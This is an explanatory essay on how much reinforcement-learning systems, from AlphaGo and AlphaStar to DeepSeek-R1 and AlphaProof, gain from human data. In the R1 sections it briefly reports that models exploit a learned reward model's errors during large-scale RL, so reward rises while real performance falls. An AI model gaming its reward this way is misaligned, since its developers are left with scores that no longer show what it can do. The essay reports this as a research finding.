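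In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) acknowledge that the other changes helped, but give most of the credit to the new algorithm. They write that it is more powerful because human knowledge no longer limits it. Master's strength supports only the first claim, because Master used the new algorithm and was far stronger than AlphaGo Lee even though it had started from human knowledge. Dropping that knowledge accounts for at most the 327-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero, and that gap also includes the effects of the designed features, the fast simulations and possibly the amount of training.

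A clean test would train two copies of AlphaGo Zero with the same network, inputs and number of self-play games, but train one of them on human games first. If the two ended equally strong, the human games would have saved some early training and done no harm. If the copy that started with human games stayed weaker however long it trained, Sutton would have strong evidence that human data can hold a learner back. DeepMind's papers on these programs do not report such a test.

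### What Sutton and Patel make of it

In his interview with Patel, Sutton said AlphaZero was an improvement because it "did not use human knowledge" and learned from experience alone. He asked why anyone would bring in others' expertise when this had worked so well. Patel had just pointed out that the architecture was different too, but accepted that AlphaZero used a more general method. On the Dwarkesh Podcast a week later, Patel stressed instead that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human data.

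In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero. They applied one algorithm to all three games, training a separate network for each, starting from random play. In Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, after nine hours of training, it played 1,000 games against the leading program Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo.

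These results are good evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson, because Stockfish and Elmo judged positions with rules that people had written and tuned by hand. But neither program had learned by imitating human games, so AlphaZero's wins against them are little evidence about whether starting from imitation helps. The Go match doesn't help answer that question either, since both programs in it had started from random play. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's value estimates on the final result of each game, although Sutton told Patel that it used temporal-difference learning, his own method of learning from changes in a prediction before the final result is known.

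AlphaZero surpassed human abilities without prior human knowledge, but the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had learned from millions of human moves and used what it learned in every search. Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), a podcast interview with Silver, uses both systems as examples for the era of experience, and its description wrongly credits AlphaGo, as well as AlphaZero, with surpassing human abilities without prior human knowledge.

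Sutton is right that the best Go program DeepMind reported in 2017 needed no human games, and that its designers got there by simplifying the system. Patel is right that a program can start from human games and still far surpass human play. He also concludes that human data stops helping at sufficient scale. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because no published run shows how starting from human games would have affected AlphaGo Zero.

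The order of events supports Patel more than Sutton. Sutton expects people who start from human knowledge to get locked into that approach, yet the DeepMind team went from a program that imitated people to one that didn't in about two years. In AlphaGo Lee, the team trained the value network on repeated rounds of AlphaGo's own games, a change that Silver and colleagues describe as a first step towards AlphaGo Zero. Long before, NeuroGo and RLGO had also learned to judge positions from games against themselves, but they reached only a weak amateur level. Larger networks, more computing power and training on the results of search later made self-play succeed. In the meantime, human games allowed DeepMind to build a strong program and find out what worked. Sutton may still be right that laboratories with a product to protect get locked in.

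### Why Go is a special case

AlphaGo Zero still used some human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a way of scoring, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The rules are by far the most useful of these, because the program can use them to work out exactly what position each move leads to, and so look many moves ahead without playing any of them. With search, the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185. When it played the move its network ranked highest, without searching, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the first AlphaGo. The network was also trained to match the search's results, so the training method itself would not have worked without exact rules. An assistant has no comparable rules for working out how a customer will respond to an email.

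The rules also let a program practise quickly and safely. At one game a day, a person would need more than 79,000 years to play the 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days, and its mistakes had no consequences outside the computer. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 16 to train the networks. That split makes sense when a computer can generate all the experience. A model learning to run a business or treat patients has to wait for people to act and for results to arrive.

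Every game of Go also has a winner, since White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second and the half point rules out ties. The researchers still had to choose their scoring rules carefully, because the usual human rules do not give a well-defined score if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. Most language tasks are much further from having an exact score. Two good lawyers may disagree about which of two contracts is better, and the answer may depend on a dispute that happens years later.

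Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. The first games include both wins and losses, and later games stay close enough to learn from because the opponent improves with the program. Developers of language models, by contrast, have to find or build harder tasks as the models improve.

AlphaGo Zero also received much more detailed feedback from each game than a language model usually gets from an attempt, because its search produced a training target for every move. Patel says in his introduction to *Eric Jang*, a 2026 conversation about building AlphaGo, that simple RL on a language model has to determine which of more than 100,000 tokens mattered. A longer search over tokens would not necessarily solve this, because the search needs a reliable way to judge whether a partial answer is going well.

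Programming and formal mathematics share some of these advantages, since a computer can run a program or check a proof as often as necessary. Even other games can lack some of them. In StarCraft, self-play alone did worse than training that began with human games. Ordinary language differs from Go more fundamentally, because a message succeeds only if its reader understands it, whereas a Go program can win with moves that no person would choose. Two networks that started from nothing and practised only with each other might develop an efficient code, but to learn that people in France call bread "pain", they would have to read what people wrote or talk to them.

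## What StarCraft, Minecraft and Diplomacy show about human data

In StarCraft and Minecraft, human data mainly helped programs find behaviour that earns a reward, which they might also have found by other means. In Diplomacy, where players need one another's help, programs also learned from it how people play, which they could not have learned through self-play. In all three games, programs did much better when training kept them close to human play throughout RL than when they only started from it.

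### StarCraft

In StarCraft II, two players each build an economy and an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. Both act at the same time, and neither sees everything the other is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not search ahead.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) why self-play has trouble finding new strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground units would benefit from aircraft only if it constructed the right buildings, produced the aircraft and used them well, which takes a precise sequence of thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts lose games, so RL makes the program less likely to try again.

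AlphaStar therefore relied heavily on human games. It first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. During RL, a KL penalty helped keep its action probabilities close to the imitator's. The main agents also sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which a player produced the first 20 buildings and units.

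With imitation learning alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players on the official server. It then spent 44 days playing against earlier versions of itself and against agents that specialised in finding its weaknesses. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players.

Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
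| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" bot has 418, so the agent without human data should win only about 18% of its games against the Very Easy bot. Starting RL from the imitator helped a lot, but RL then added only 84 points to the imitator's rating. With the penalty, it added 464. Most of the benefit of RL in this test therefore depended on staying near human play throughout, whereas Patel's argument is about where learning should start.

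The test used one map, one of the game's three factions and limited training, so it doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. In Dota 2, a team game with similar difficulties, OpenAI's program beat professionals without learning from human games, although its designers wrote detailed rewards by hand and simplified some rules. The comparison also doesn't include an agent that had the penalty removed after it became strong, when AlphaStar might no longer have needed human play. Other StarCraft researchers have continued to start from human play. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a program that imitated human replays before RL, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) is a benchmark for learning from recorded games alone.

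### Minecraft with human video

Minecraft has no opponent to set the right level of difficulty. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, craft a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, smelt iron and make an iron pickaxe, then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI agent on online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed. Sutton pointed to this gap when he said that nobody shows a pupil the muscle movements behind a word. To fill it, the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their keys and mouse. A network trained on these recordings learned to work out each action from the frames before and after it, and got 90.6% of key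 presses right. It then labelled 70,000 hours of video for another network to imitate. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been enough. The gap was easy to fill partly because every player uses the same controls, whereas human and robot bodies differ much more.

The researchers next used RL, giving the agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and a reward for each item along the way. An agent that began with random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. Even when facing a tree, an agent must attack for 60 steps in a row to get one log. If it attacks with probability 1/2 at each step, its chance of doing this is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

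An agent that began RL from the video imitator learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt iron. The most successful agent also imitated videos of the first minutes of a game before RL began. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes (compared with 57% for people with the same goal), collected diamonds in almost 20% (people, 15%) and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% (people, 12%).

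This agent also needed a KL penalty. Without it, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent got no further than crafting tables. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which also affects language models. The imitation data showed people using furnaces, but the agent could get no reward for that skill until it had gathered stone. Before then, the RL updates that improved its wood-chopping could erase skills needed for later steps. The penalty preserved those skills until the agent could get reward for using them.

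### Minecraft without human play

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues showed in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) that their agent, DreamerV3, could find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which took about nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's imitation stage alone had taken nine days on 720 processors. But even by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

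The two projects set different tasks:

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes | Diamond within 30 minutes |
| Reward | For each item on the way, generally more for later ones | +1 for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond |
| Actions | Mouse and keyboard, including dragging items in menus | One choice from a list, with ready-made crafting actions |
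| Input | Screen image | Small image, plus numbers for items held, health and hunger |
| Learned world model | No | Yes |

In both projects, people used rewards to tell the agent which items lead to a diamond, so the rewards are more alike than the phrase "without human data" suggests. The actions differ much more. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, and its designers changed how block breaking and jumping worked so that it didn't have to hold a key down for long.

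Hafner and colleagues also tested three standard RL algorithms on this simplified version, again without human data. Their average total reward per episode, which is roughly the number of items obtained, was 5.1 for PPO, 6.3 for Rainbow and 7.1 for IMPALA, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. None of the three found a diamond, but they all got well past collecting logs, the step at which OpenAI's untrained agent had failed. The simpler actions therefore probably explain how the agents could start learning from scratch, and the world model helps explain why DreamerV3 got further.

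The world model compresses the agent's observations into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end, given the agent's action. The policy then trains on sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, with a value function to account for later rewards. On 14 other tasks, performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on learning from rewards. This supports Sutton's view that reward is a small part of what an agent learns from.

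DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn to find diamonds in Minecraft without data from human play when people have made the controls easier, but not that it can do so with a mouse and keyboard.

### Why Dreamer 4 returned to human play

Two of DreamerV3's creators, Danijar Hafner and Timothy Lillicrap, have since gone back to human data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It uses a mouse and keyboard and never plays the real game during training. They chose this restriction with robots in mind, because a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises.

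Dreamer 4 learns a world model from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by OpenAI's paid players and learns to imitate their actions. It then improves by RL inside the world model, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. In hour-long episodes of the real game, it made iron pickaxes 29% of the time and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, which was pretrained on text and images, made iron pickaxes 11% of the time.

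Despite Sutton's doubts, Dreamer 4 learned a good deal about the effects of its own actions from human play. Its world model responded to a human player's actions accurately enough for the player to complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall. Most of this knowledge came from video alone, since a version with key and mouse records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours predicted the effects of actions nearly as well.

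Practice in the real game still seems hard to replace. After 1.3 million episodes of RL in the game, OpenAI's agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. It had also imitated far more human play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of real practice, but the gap is large.

### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including a rival's. Only one player can win outright, but winning without help is almost impossible. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a program on more than 150,000 human games and then continued training it with self-play.

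In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games. It began with random weights and learned by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. A program as good as its opponents would score one-seventh, or 14.3%.

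| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot, which learned from human games | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run supplied the single copy |
| A program that continued by RL from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA dominated when most of the players were copies of it, but did poorly when it was alone among programs that played more like people. It did even worse among copies of a program trained by the same method in a separate run, so weak play alone does not explain its poor results.

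Suppose France and Germany can capture a province together if one attacks and the other supports the attack. Either country can attack, but the plan works only if both choose the same arrangement. In a group where France always attacks, or one where Germany always does, neither country gains by changing its orders alone. A French player who moves from the first group to the second will attack without support and fail. The rules don't make one arrangement better than the other, so self-play can settle on either.

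If the agent gives orders a in position s, and the other players give orders b, the probability of reaching position s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_others(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over all possible b. The rules of the game determine the last term. The term π_others is the probability that the other players give those orders, and it can only come from information about them. When the others are people, records of human play are therefore information about the agent's environment. Self-play puts copies of the agent in their place, and the agent learns to succeed in a world of copies.

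A Go program also faces an opponent whose moves are uncertain, but it doesn't need to know that opponent's habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play leads towards a strategy that doesn't lose to anyone on average. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that require cooperation, even with unlimited computing power.

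Their program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play while staying close to a model τ that imitated people. When choosing orders, it maximises

expected score − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

and the resulting probability of an order a approaches a value proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q is the expected score. Suppose people choose the usual order 90% of the time and an alternative 10%, but the alternative would raise the score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the program picks the alternative only 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so 94% of the time. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of λ values, so that some stick closely to human habits and others think more strategically. It uses a low λ for its own orders, which lets it depart from human play when there is enough to gain.

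In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DORA scored 13%, and a version that started from human play but had no pull towards it scored 15%. Without the pull, that version's moves became less and less human during training, so starting from human play gave it little lasting advantage.

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people who did not know which player was the program. One version of Diplodocus ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 27%, and the other ranked third. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly outscored DORA.

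### How far this applies to language

Bakhtin and colleagues consider language the clearest example of their argument, because agents that learned to communicate only from each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Ineffable Intelligence's investors hope its system will rediscover language without human data, but the DORA results suggest that even agents from two separate runs of such a system might not understand each other.

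Such a system could still learn human conventions without imitating text, by talking to people and seeing how they respond. That would be slow, since even the Diplomacy tournament needed 62 people for 200 games, whereas human writing already records an enormous number of exchanges. Learning conventions therefore requires information about people, and recorded data is the easiest large source to use, but it doesn't follow that the agent should copy what people do. Diplodocus used its imitator partly to predict the other players, and then chose a good response.

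This also weakens Sutton's objection that a language model predicts what a person would say and not what will happen. When an agent negotiates a price or answers a customer, what the other person says next is a large part of what happens, so a model that predicts what people say also predicts part of what will happen.

The argument is weaker for tasks where success doesn't depend on how people react. A valid proof stays valid whoever reads it, so a machine could find one without knowing how mathematicians usually write. It would need human conventions to understand the question and explain the answer, but not necessarily to do the reasoning in between. A KL penalty on a language model's text applies to the reasoning as well as the explanation. It discourages the model from giving words new meanings, which is useful, but also discourages unfamiliar ways of reasoning that might work better.

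## How reasoning models build on a base of human text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers train these models by RL on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. Because a checker grades only the result, a model could in principle learn methods nobody has written down. But two well-documented early systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof, were first trained on human text, and later experiments help explain what they gained from it.

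### How often a group of attempts teaches a model anything

Ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 match one particular solution with a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. A pretrained model does far better, but even occasional successes may not be enough, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group among 16 attempts is

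1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

Here (1 − p)¹⁶ is the chance that all 16 fail, and p¹⁶ is the chance that all 16 succeed. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. If every problem had the same p and training never changed it, the run would have contained this many mixed groups:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups in the whole run |
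|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% | 333,000 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 271,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 49,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 530 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 5 |

In practice, p changes during training because each rewarded success makes similar successes more likely. A small difference in how often a model initially succeeds can therefore determine whether it improves quickly or not at all.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, saw this in three small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu trained the models on each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then tested them on problems that chain two to four operations. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After 150 rounds of GRPO, the two Qwen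 models still solved none.

Qu then gave copies of the models 100 worked examples of such chains before RL. After this, one Qwen model succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts, and GRPO raised this to 45%. The third model, Gemma, reached 48% after GRPO without any worked chains. According to its training logs, before RL it could solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to begin improving it.

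Knowing every step of a solution is not enough for RL if the model never puts the steps together. Qu's examples were synthetic, so the early successes that RL needs do not have to come from human text.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and its successor R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published the research in September. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to reason without copying human solutions. They suspected, much as Sutton would, that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored. People's written solutions also often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them.

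DeepSeek's researchers applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. They gave the model a short instruction to reason before answering. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer as instructed. The researchers did not use a learned reward model for this training because they had found that models learn to exploit a reward model's errors during large-scale RL.

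Nothing in the reward described how to reason. Even so, the instruction was useful only because the base model could already read it.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Some of this gain could come from problems the model had already seen, since the base model's training text ran to July 2024, several months after the competition. The researchers had removed passages that matched test questions, but they acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after July 2024, so memorised problems can't explain most of its ability.

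The model's answers grew longer throughout training, reaching thousands of tokens, because longer reasoning led to more correct answers. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one passage, the model stops and reconsiders an equation, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

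Part of that late change may have come from raising the limit on answer length. The researchers doubled the limit at step 8,200, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The base model also used many of the reflective words before RL began, so RL made those words much more common but did not introduce them. This does not settle whether RL can also create abilities that the base model lacks.

The successful programs for StarCraft and Diplomacy stayed close to human play throughout RL, whereas R1-Zero was trained with no limit on how far it could move from human text. GRPO's KL penalty discouraged divergence from a reference model, but every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the penalty only slowed the model's movement away from human text.

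People found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text, within a single chain of reasoning. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so training did not penalize the switching.

### What "Zero" means

The "Zero" in R1-Zero means that the researchers used no supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights, but R1-Zero started with a model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens that included human-written text.

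Some of the pretraining text was probably not written by humans. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues write that they collected only ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. However, some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The text also included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers say this exposure allowed the base model to generate plausible solutions from which RL could select the good ones.

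If R1-Zero's base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each training problem, matching its initial score on AIME, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure was probably lower, but R1-Zero clearly began with plenty to learn from. Its success is good evidence that a strong base model does not need a further set of human solutions before RL, but not that training can do without human data altogether, as Silver plans.

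### How examples came back in R1

R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions and at writing, so DeepSeek built R1 for general use. This time the researchers began with a few thousand worked examples, which they called cold-start data. They made them mostly from R1-Zero's own output:

1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems several times each, and the researchers kept the correct, readable solutions.
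2. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
3. A language model rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results.

The researchers fine-tuned the base model on these examples and then applied RL, with an extra reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly by sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones. They then added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the full set. A last round of RL produced R1.

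| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Base model after the cold-start examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| The same, after RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Base model after the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

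The base model scored 15.6% on AIME, and 59.0% after imitating a few thousand examples. Imitation therefore provided about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero achieved through RL, with a small fraction of the computation. RL for R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, while producing all the fine-tuning data for R1 took 5,000. Guo and colleagues describe the 59.0% as a partial loss of R1-Zero's reasoning ability, but the model that scored it had not gone through R1-Zero's training.

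Those examples would not have existed without R1-Zero, so RL was still necessary. RL used a lot of compute to find successful solutions, which SFT then passed on with much less. Imitation learning and learning from experience can therefore support each other in either order, and the demonstrations can come from a model that learned from experience.

R1 still scored below R1-Zero on CNMO, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5% to R1-Zero's 75.8%. Sutton might expect this from a model that people had pushed towards a human style. A smaller experiment slightly supports that view, since a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for staying in one language did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in coding than without that reward. However, R1 also had to learn many other tasks, and it did much better than R1-Zero in programming contests, so the human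 style may not be what held it back.

Tasks without a reliable checker needed more human input. For general questions, the researchers used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. When they trained with these reward models for longer, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up RL remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a model can learn to score higher without writing better.

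Language models have since won olympiad gold and solved a Millennium Prize problem, so R1's scores are now of historical interest. DeepSeek also went back to using SFT before GRPO for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, rather than making R1-Zero's recipe its standard.

### AlphaProof and the supply of problems

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because their correctness is hard to determine. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids that difficulty by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the system, whose network has 3 billion parameters. Its training had four parts:

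1. In pretraining, the network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times.
2. In SFT, it learned from about 300,000 steps of human proofs in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Each example paired the current state of a proof with the step a person took next.
3. A Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
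4. In RL, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and Lean checked its work.

AlphaProof searches much as AlphaZero does, but its network estimates how many more steps a proof will need instead of who will win. Each step reduces the reward by one point, which favours short proofs. A faulty translation can still make a useful exercise, because AlphaProof can learn by proving the statement false.

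As with mixed groups, the program that assigns problems prioritizes those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It also prioritizes new problems, and lowers the priority of problems that AlphaProof always or never solves. If a problem remains unsolved, later attempts get more computing time, up to a limit.

Of its own attempts, AlphaProof learned only from the successful proofs and disproofs. The network trained to predict their steps, so this part of RL has the same form as SFT on the model's own successes. Steps from Mathlib also made up 10% of every training batch throughout RL. Human examples therefore continued to influence AlphaProof well after its initial training, as they did in StarCraft, though by a different method.

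Human proofs were a tiny fraction of the proofs AlphaProof learned from. In their April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton wrote that it began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. The difference in computing time was even larger. Supervised fine-tuning took about 10 days on one of Google's AI chips, while the main reinforcement learning phase took the equivalent of 80,000 days on one chip.

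Neither ratio measures how much the human proofs mattered. A Lean step is a line of text that must follow strict rules and refer correctly to the objects in the current proof. A network writing random characters would almost never produce a valid step, so it would have almost nothing to search. Once a network can write valid steps, more human proofs may matter much less than its own practice.

Problems written by people were important too. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach all the others. AlphaProof therefore needed millions of different statements to work on, and translating them from the original problems took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the main RL phase. To solve them, AlphaProof used definitions and theorems that people had written in Mathlib.

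At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

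AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved, far longer than contestants get, and kept learning during that time. Gemini wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them with RL. On a set of past olympiad problems, the system solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one chip and 43.7% with 12 hours. It solved 58.3% with this extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Easier versions help for the same reason that worked examples helped Qu's models, because both give a model successes to learn from when it cannot solve the original problem.

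The language models that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so Lean isn't necessary for olympiad mathematics. But checking a proof in Lean still gives a much more reliable reward than having a person or model read it.

### Why one model improved and another did not

Two base models can begin with similar scores and improve by very different amounts under the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters each. The models learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first, but after 250 steps of RL with PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

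The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL began, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, it checked its results and changed its approach more often, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and then repeated the RL. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. Fine-tuning it instead on empty reasoning, or on meaningless filler as long as the solutions, left it at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement.

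One test first trained Llama only on solutions that showed the same habits but reached the wrong answer. After RL, Llama performed just as well as when the solutions had been correct. It needed to learn a way of searching for answers from the examples, and the reward could then teach it which answers were right.

Sutton objects that a model cannot learn from pretraining alone which of its habits are good. In this experiment, Llama did not have to, because RL selected among the four habits it had already learned by imitation, making checking and changing approach more common and the other two rarer. Qwen also moved away from the human style of checking during RL. Early on, it would write that a product was too high, but later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

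A model can also learn the habits from mathematical text other than examples of the game. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by how often the four habits appeared, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers. They then gave Llama further next-token training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Llama again matched Qwen after RL when the text was rich in the habits, but improved little when the text mostly lacked them, even though the same model had rewritten both sets.

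In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, few showed the writer checking their work or changing approach. People usually publish the finished solution and leave out the failed attempts. Pretraining on more of the same text may be an inefficient way to prepare a model for RL, and a small amount of carefully chosen text may work better. But the evidence comes from two small models and one number game, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

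### Examples that disappear during training

A model can also benefit from worked examples without training to copy them. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) started RL by putting two solved examples before a training problem half the time, then gradually reduced that rate to zero. The model trained only on its own attempts. This is close to what Karpathy considered the nearest equivalent of a person learning from an example.

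One test used Q, a programming language for financial databases that rarely appears in public code. The starting model had already had extra pretraining on Q. Before RL, it solved none of the test problems, or 0.4% with examples in the prompt. After ordinary GRPO, it wrote valid Q code 89% of the time, but only 5.0% of its programs passed all their tests. With the temporary examples during training, 26.3% passed, even though the model saw no examples during testing.

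Even at a success rate of 0.4%, about one in every 32 groups of eight attempts, the group size used here, would contain both successes and failures. The reward also gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so the model could learn even when no program was fully correct.

The method also improved on GRPO on five simple puzzles with each of two models, by between about one and 22 percentage points. With a different RL algorithm, however, it made performance worse on two of the five puzzles. On one, which involved rearranging grids of numbers, success fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues suggest that the examples have to suit the task.

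### How much computing goes to pretraining and to RL

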